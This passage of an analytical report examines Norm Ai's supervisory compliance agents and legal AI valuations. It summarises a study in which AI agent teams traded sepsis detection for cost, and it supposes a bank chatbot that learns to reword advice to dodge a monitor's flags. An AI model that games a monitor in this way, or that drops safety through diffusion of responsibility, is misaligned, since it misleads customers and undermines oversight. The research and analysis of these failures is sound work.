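*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. The rest cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445.

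Each team had a manager and eight programmers. Teams generally gave more weight to cost and missed more cases than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for the next two.

The researchers then tried to make the teams behave more like single agents. They had programmers review one another's work, gave each programmer a separate reviewer, and had the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program's safety and the power to change any part of it, worked better. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across five models.

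| Arrangement | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 percentage points |
| Written safety document | 15.2 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written safety document | 31.8 |

The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

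A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, produced a similar ranking but weaker evidence for this explanation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, so a team's behaviour on one task did not reliably predict its behaviour on the other. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals. Most checks on a bank's chatbot would not involve such a stark conflict.

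Norm Ai's supervisory agents resemble the safety lead in having written rules, a single job and the power to stop or change an output. But an agent that checks messages one at a time also resembles the reviewers who approved each part of the program and missed the problem with the whole. The bank's chatbot might ask the customer's age, praise bonds, mention the fund and then send an application form. Each message could pass on its own even though the conversation steers her towards buying. Norm Ai says its agents consider the context of an interaction when deciding whether it needs a disclosure, so they may catch this pattern, but the company has not reported how often they do.

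A supervisory agent can also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. In the earlier example, it missed 50 of 1,000 bad replies. Suppose half of the bad replies come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, and the supervisory agent misses 80% of those. It would then miss 400 of them and 25 of the rest, or 425 in total. Using a model from another developer might help, but *ScrapeBench* found that agents from five different companies almost all ignored the same kind of rule. The study did not test whether one model could catch another's mistakes.

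In the sepsis experiment, the safety lead ran on the same model as its team and still helped. The teams' main problem was that no agent took responsibility, not that the model couldn't spot the danger. Assigning responsibility clearly would probably not correct a misunderstanding of the law that all the agents shared. Rules written by Norm Ai's legal engineers might, if the engineers anticipated the misunderstanding.

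Checking an agent can also change how it behaves. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) warns that agents learn to optimise whatever their developers measure and neglect the rest. It introduces MAC-Bench, a test that follows each step an agent takes when completing the task conflicts with obeying the rules. If the bank trained its chatbot to avoid the supervisory agent's flags, the chatbot might learn to write "many customers choose this fund" instead of "you should buy this fund". There would be fewer flags, but customers would receive much the same advice.

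Norm Ai's product could be useful even if law is a poor guide for much more powerful AI, because a bank has to follow financial regulations either way. For the same reason, success at a bank would be only weak evidence for Nay's broader claim about human values. A buyer mainly needs to know what share of violations the agents catch across whole conversations, and how many harmless messages they block. The bank should name an employee responsible for the chatbot. Otherwise, the chatbot's developers may rely on the supervisory agent to catch problems while the compliance team assumes the developers have already fixed them.

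## How does Norm Ai compare with its rivals, and what would justify its valuation?

Investors value Norm Ai at $1.2 billion, compared with $15.5 billion for Harvey and $8.8 billion for Legora, the two leading sellers of AI software to lawyers. Whether Norm Ai's valuation is reasonable depends mainly on its revenue, which it has not disclosed. The valuation would imply annual revenue of about $31 million at Harvey's ratio of valuation to revenue, or about $600 million at a ratio more typical of a service business.

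### Software sellers and law practices

Some of Norm Ai's rivals sell software and leave the legal work to their customers, while others practise law directly or through an affiliated firm. A dash in the table means the sources give no figure.

| Company | Group | Business model | Customers | Money raised | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Software | AI tools for lawyers | More than 3,000, including 80% of the top 100 law firms | More than $1.5 billion | $15.5 billion (September 2026) |
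| Legora | Software | AI tools for lawyers | More than 2,400 | At least $1.15 billion | $8.8 billion (October 2026) |
| Manifest OS | Software | AI tools for lawyers | Lawyers | At least $60 million | $750 million (April 2026) |
| Norm Ai | Law practice | AI agents, plus an affiliated law firm | Large financial institutions | More than $260 million | $1.2 billion (July 2026) |
| Crosby | Law practice | Contract review by AI and lawyers | More than 100 companies | $85.8 million | $400 million, reported (March 2026) |
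| Eudia | Law practice | AI tools, plus a law firm in Arizona | In-house legal teams | Up to $105 million | – |
| Lawhive | Law practice | Routine legal work | Individuals and small businesses | At least $60 million | – |
| General Legal | Law practice | Commercial contracts | Growing start-ups | $11.5 million | – |
| Blackletter | Law practice | Corporate, commercial and employment work | 75 clients | $6 million | – |
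| Garfield | Law practice | Small claims and debt recovery | People and businesses with unpaid debts | – | – |
| Carta Law | Law practice | AI-native law firm | – | – | – |

Ambrogi (2026) calculated Harvey's total in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. Harvey was worth $5 billion in the summer of 2025, according to Lewallen (2026) in *Harvey hits $15.5bn valuation in largest fundraising round yet*, so its valuation has tripled in little more than a year. Legora's has risen even faster, from $1.8 billion in October 2025, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI has officially Entered Silly Money Territory* (2026), to $8.8 billion post-money, according to Law360's *Legora Hits $8.8B Valuation In $550M Funding Round*. Legora's total in the table adds its $550 million October round to the $600 million Series D mentioned in LawSites' *Norm Ai Hits Unicorn Status With $120M Series C*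 (2026) and excludes earlier funding.

Manifest OS is harder to classify because Bloomberg Law's *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value* (2026) calls it a legal firm in the headline but describes a start-up that sells software to lawyers. Its founder, Dan Mishin, wants to end the billable hour. Manifest OS reached almost two-thirds of Norm Ai's valuation in only its Series A, which makes Norm Ai's valuation look less unusual for this market.

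Crosby reviews and marks up commercial contracts in under an hour. Its lawyers accept direct liability for the work, according to *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers* by Lux Capital, a Crosby investor. The Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding* confirms the $60 million for its latest round, but the $400 million valuation comes from YesPress, a weaker source. Crosby has also bid for some assets of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a large New York law firm that suddenly decided to wind down, according to The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal*. Weil was known for big deals and restructurings, so Crosby may soon expand beyond routine contracts.

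Eudia is closest to Norm Ai in structure, because it sells software to in-house teams and also has a law firm, Eudia Counsel. Fortune (2025) reported that Eudia's Series A in February 2025 raised "up to" $105 million, a phrase that usually means some of the money depends on later conditions. Stanford CodeX's *Eudia* still listed that total in November 2026.

The other law practices mostly serve smaller clients. Lawhive, a British company now expanding in the United States, raised a $60 million Series B (Kahn, 2026, *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm*). General Legal advertises contracts at $500 per deal (Y Combinator, *General Legal*) and reached $11.5 million in funding in three months (Artificial Lawyer, 2026, *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months*). Two former leaders of the AI developer Cohere helped found Blackletter, which has attracted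 its 75 clients since June. One of those founders, Jonathan Rosenbluth, said he rejects the term "AI-native" because it suggests cheap and fast work (Nichols, 2026, *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn't want you to call his new law*).

Few of these firms would compete with Norm Law for a client like Blackstone. Norm Law's main competitors for that work are still large law firms, many of which use Harvey or Legora.

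Some of Norm Ai's investors have also backed its rivals. Coatue joined Harvey's September round, and Bain Capital Ventures has invested in Crosby. Their investment in Norm Ai is therefore stronger evidence that they expect legal AI to grow than that they expect Norm Ai to outperform its rivals.

### Atrium, an earlier attempt

Other companies had already tried to pair technology with a separate law firm. Clearspire operated for four years on about $7 million before it closed, according to Above the Law's *Atrium Pivots Away From the Shadow of Clearspire* (2020). Justin Kan, who had founded the video-streaming site Twitch, launched a similar company, Atrium, with much more funding in 2017.

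Atrium's law firm advised start-ups, while a technology company, Atrium LTS, ran the firm's operations and built its software. LawSites' *Atrium, $75M Company That Vowed to Revolutionize Law, Shuts Down* (2020) reports that Atrium raised $10 million at its launch and $65 million a year later, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its managing partner, Augie Rakow, left in April 2019. In January 2020 the company laid off most of its lawyers and planned to build a network of professional advisers for founders instead. In March it closed and dismissed its remaining roughly 100 employees.

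Atrium's pitch was similar to Norm Law's. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, Atrium promised predictable prices, software that made legal work more efficient, and a team motivated by something other than the billable hour.

Legal Cheek's *Legal software specialist Atrium lays off all 100 employees* (2020) cites a report that Atrium never worked out how to be more efficient than a traditional law firm. Its prices left little room for inefficiency. Membership cost $500 to $1,500 a month, and Atrium grew to more than 450 client companies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Don't build a services company*. If 450 clients had all paid the top price, memberships would have brought in $8.1 million a year. Kan later spoke of laying off 180 staff. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost $27 million a year. Atrium presumably charged separately for larger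 jobs, but those would have had to bring in about $19 million a year to cover staff costs alone.

About a year after Atrium closed, Kan said he should not have built a services company, because managing so many people took more work than the reward justified. He also said Atrium should have started with a leaner team, spent longer developing something distinctive and moved sooner to a flat hourly rate. The last point is awkward for Norm Law, which charges fixed prices, because an hourly rate would have passed the cost of slow work on to Atrium's clients.

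Language models could solve the efficiency problem that Atrium had. Atrium's software automated only simple tasks, so its lawyers still had to read and draft the documents, whereas an agent can now do a first pass for a few dollars. Norm Law's clients can also pay far more than start-ups on a monthly plan. But Norm Law still needs people to recruit partners, win clients, check the work and take responsibility for mistakes. Its competitors can buy the same models, so being more efficient than a law firm of 2019 is no longer much of an advantage.

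Atrium's law firm stayed open after the technology company closed. Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes* reports that two of the firm's partners had joined just after the January layoffs, with no indication that the technology business might soon shut. Kan told reporters that investors would get some of their money back. But they had invested in the technology company, and American ownership rules kept them from owning any of the law firm. Norm Ai's investors would face the same problem if Norm Law's partners ever carried on without the company.

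### Why investors pay more for software revenue

Young companies often have no profits, so investors compare their valuations with their yearly revenue. For software companies, they usually use annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg put its ARR at just over $400 million in September 2026. Harvey's $15.5 billion valuation is about 39 times that amount.

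Service companies sell for much lower multiples than software companies, often only one or two times revenue. Consider two invented companies that each take in $100 million a year. The software company spends $20 million on serving its customers, which leaves $80 million for everything else. The service company spends $70 million, mostly on salaries, and has $30 million left. The software company's customers subscribe, and 90% of its revenue renews each year. Only half of the service company's revenue returns, because it wins its work deal by deal.

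If neither company gained a customer for five years, the software company would have a total of about $328 million left after the cost of serving its customers, and the service company about $58 million. A dollar of revenue today is therefore worth nearly six times as much at the software company, which is roughly the difference between valuing a company at ten times its revenue and at twice its revenue. Growth widens the gap because the service company must double its staff to double its revenue, while the software company mostly needs more computing power and salespeople.

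Fast growth also explains much of the variation among companies that sell software and information. The table combines company figures with estimates from two analyses by the research company Sacra, *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* and *Harvey at $150M ARR* (2025). Legora's April figures come from The Next Web (2026), which was unsure of the revenue figure's accuracy.

| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue or ARR | Multiple | Growth |
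|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | $37 billion | $7.7 billion | 4.8 | 5% in a year |
| Filevine, which sells case-management software | $3 billion | $205 million | About 15 | 58% in a year |
| Legora, April 2026 | $5.55 billion | $100 million | About 56 | – |
| Legora, October 2026 | $8.8 billion | Over $200 million | Up to 44 | Doubled in about six months |
| Harvey, December 2025 | $8 billion | $150 million | 53 | Tripled in about a year |
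| Harvey, September 2026 | $15.5 billion | Over $400 million | About 39 | More than doubled in ten months |

Fast revenue growth can quickly shrink a high multiple without any fall in valuation. If Harvey's revenue doubled every year and its valuation stayed at $15.5 billion, its multiple would drop from 39 to about 5 in three years, close to that of Thomson Reuters.

The line between software and services is less clear than these multiples suggest. Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, writes that his company has more lawyers than software engineers and employs more than 150 legal engineers, who work inside customers' teams. In August, LawFuel reported that Legora planned to expand from about 700 employees to 1,500. Investors are valuing Legora as a software company, though it also needs to hire many people to grow.

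### What $1.2 billion implies about revenue

Norm Ai (2026) gave no revenue or ARR figures in its funding announcement, so outsiders can only work backwards from the valuation. The last column of the table assumes 200 employees, roughly the number reported in July, which may include Norm Law's staff.

| Multiple | Kind of company | Implied yearly revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
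| 39 | Harvey | $31 million | About $150,000 |
| 10 | A slower-growing software company | $120 million | $600,000 |
| 2 | A service business | $600 million | $3 million |

Norm Ai almost certainly does not take in $3 million per employee. In August, Legora's ARR of about $150 million came to roughly $214,000 for each of its 700 employees. At the same rate, 200 people at Norm Ai would bring in $43 million, and the valuation would be 28 times revenue. This estimate rests on a single comparison, and Norm Ai's actual revenue could be well below it. Still, the investors must have paid a software-like multiple for revenue they expect to grow quickly.

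Whether Norm Ai deserves that multiple depends on where its revenue comes from. Stanford CodeX's *Norm AI* lists the company's revenue model as subscription, the kind investors value most. But Norm Ai's home page also offers legal AI consulting, which grows mainly by hiring.

Norm Ai can receive only the part of Norm Law's fees that the law firm pays it for technology and services. In the earlier example, a law firm with $20 million of revenue paid its supplier $6 million, $5 million of which went on costs. At two times revenue, payments of that size would account for $12 million of Norm Ai's valuation, or 1%. To support the full $1.2 billion at that multiple, the payments would have to reach $600 million. If Norm Law paid the same share of its revenue as the firm in the example, it would need revenue of $2 billion, about what Sidley Austin earned when Mike Schmidtberger became its chair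 in 2018.

Revenue from an affiliate also deserves more scrutiny than revenue from unrelated customers. Suppose Norm Ai lent Norm Law $10 million and the firm spent it on Norm Ai's technology. Norm Ai could record $10 million of sales, which at Harvey's multiple would add $390 million to its valuation, though no outside client had paid anything. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a careful buyer of the shares would ask how much revenue comes from Norm Law, how much from Norm Ai's own investors and how much from everyone else.

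If Norm Ai publishes a revenue figure, readers will need to know whether it includes the law firm's fees. US accounting rules can require a company that controls another business by contract to include that business in its own accounts, and some companies that manage medical practices report the practices' revenue this way.

### What the $30 trillion measures

The $30 trillion that Norm Ai's clients manage cannot fill this gap, because it measures the clients' size and not what they pay.

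The asset total is consistent with revenue of $31 million, about $1 for every million dollars of those assets, and with revenue of $600 million, about $20 per million. The number of clients is also unclear, because the world's four largest asset managers together manage more than $30 trillion. The total on the company's home page had risen to $35 trillion by October, but the increase could come from a single large client, or partly from rising markets.

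The figure has some value as evidence because large financial institutions vet their suppliers carefully. A small company that has passed several of those reviews has already completed a process that would delay a new competitor.

### The case for the price

Norm Law is trying to enter a far larger market than the one for legal software. Junestrand describes legal work as a roughly trillion-dollar industry that spends only about 4% of its money on software. That leaves about $960 billion, much of it for lawyers' time. Harvey and Legora are paid from the software budget, which they hope to enlarge, while Norm Law can charge for the legal work itself. The $600 million in the table's bottom row would be only 0.06% of the industry.

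Artificial Lawyer argued that the Series C could help Norm Ai develop its service in a way that many larger traditional firms would struggle to match. Law firms usually pay most of their profits to the partners each year and can't sell shares to outsiders, so a firm that wanted to spend $120 million on technology would have to borrow the money or ask its partners to give up income.

Given Eudia's similar structure and Crosby's ambitions, Samir Kaul of Khosla Ventures overstated the case when he called Norm Ai the "only credible path" to AI-native legal work at institutional scale. But most of the AI-native firms serve start-ups, small businesses or individuals, and none has announced a group of senior partners comparable to Norm Law's.

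The growth investors need is high but has precedent in this market. Suppose they want to triple their money in five years and expect the company to be valued at ten times revenue by then, a lower multiple than today's. Norm Ai would have to be worth $3.6 billion, ignoring any new shares it issues, and would need revenue of $360 million. If its revenue is $31 million now, it would have to grow by about 63% a year. Harvey went from $50 million to more than $400 million in less than two years, but it did so by selling software. Norm Law's growth is limited by how fast it can recruit experienced attorneys and by the need to avoid conflicts between clients.

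Supervisory agents, which monitor other companies' AI, could provide a second source of growth. The Next Web describes this as a fast-growing niche, although other funded start-ups are already in it. The agents don't depend on Norm Law and would probably earn the subscription revenue that supports a high multiple.

### The case that legal AI is overvalued

LawFuel puts Harvey and Legora at 40 to 60 times revenue, compared with 5 to 8 times for Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis. At Thomson Reuters' multiple of 4.8, Harvey would need $3.2 billion in revenue to justify the valuation at which investors just bought in. For those investors to triple their money, Harvey would need $9.7 billion, which is more than Thomson Reuters' total revenue and about a quarter of the legal industry's software spending implied by Junestrand's figures.

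Norm Ai's valuation depends partly on those of its rivals, because investors use them as a guide. If the going multiple of revenue fell from 39 to 10, Norm Ai would have to nearly quadruple its revenue to keep its present valuation. The Next Web warned in April that Legora's valuation left almost no room for slower growth, and that it would be harder to justify if law firms stopped paying for both Legora and Harvey. Sacra found that firms hold licences for both products and switch them between lawyers as needed. This gives firms little reason to accept a higher price for either.

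The market already shows signs of correcting. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that Legora was negotiating a valuation above $10 billion, but the round closed in October at $8.8 billion, even though ARR had risen by about a third in the meantime. Both companies' multiples have fallen since their previous rounds because their revenue grew faster than their valuations. This weakens the claim that investors are ignoring revenue, but it doesn't show that they have stopped overpaying.

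Competition from the companies that make the language models is a more serious threat. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to legal AI companies and also sells AI for legal work. In 2025, according to Sacra, general models became so good at legal reasoning that Harvey abandoned the specialised legal model it had trained. Harvey has since resumed training, and in 2026 it released Tenet, an adapted version of a model that anyone can download. Legora mostly builds on other companies' models. Junestrand argues that each improvement in them improves Legora's product, but he concedes that the models stop being an advantage once every serious competitor uses the same ones.

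The same improvements would make Norm Ai's agents better and cheaper to run, but they would also make it easier for an institution like Blackstone to build agents with its own lawyers and a subscription to a general model. Norm Ai's best protection is probably the affiliated law firm, since a model maker is unlikely to recruit partners from Sidley Austin, manage conflicts and accept malpractice liability. This is awkward for investors, who can't own the law firm and would normally pay the lowest multiple for a service business.

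Established law firms already have partners, clients and decades of documents, and some are now building the technology. HSF Kramer, for example, hired the six Norm Ai legal engineers for this work. Artificial Lawyer wrote that Kirkland & Ellis is having "its own major legal AI moment". These firms have less reason than Norm Law to cut the hours they bill, and most had a very profitable 2025. That may make them slow to change, but they have the money to respond if clients begin to leave.

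James Sutton, the founder of Carta Law, expects a much faster change. In *Rise of the machines* (Cox, 2026), he says AI-native firms could take up to 75% of the legal market in three years and eventually all of it. Sutton runs such a firm, so he has an interest in the prediction, and three-quarters of a trillion-dollar industry is far more work than today's small AI-native firms could take on by 2029. That could happen only if the large existing firms rebuilt themselves around AI, and Norm Law would then compete with firms that had the same technology and many more lawyers.
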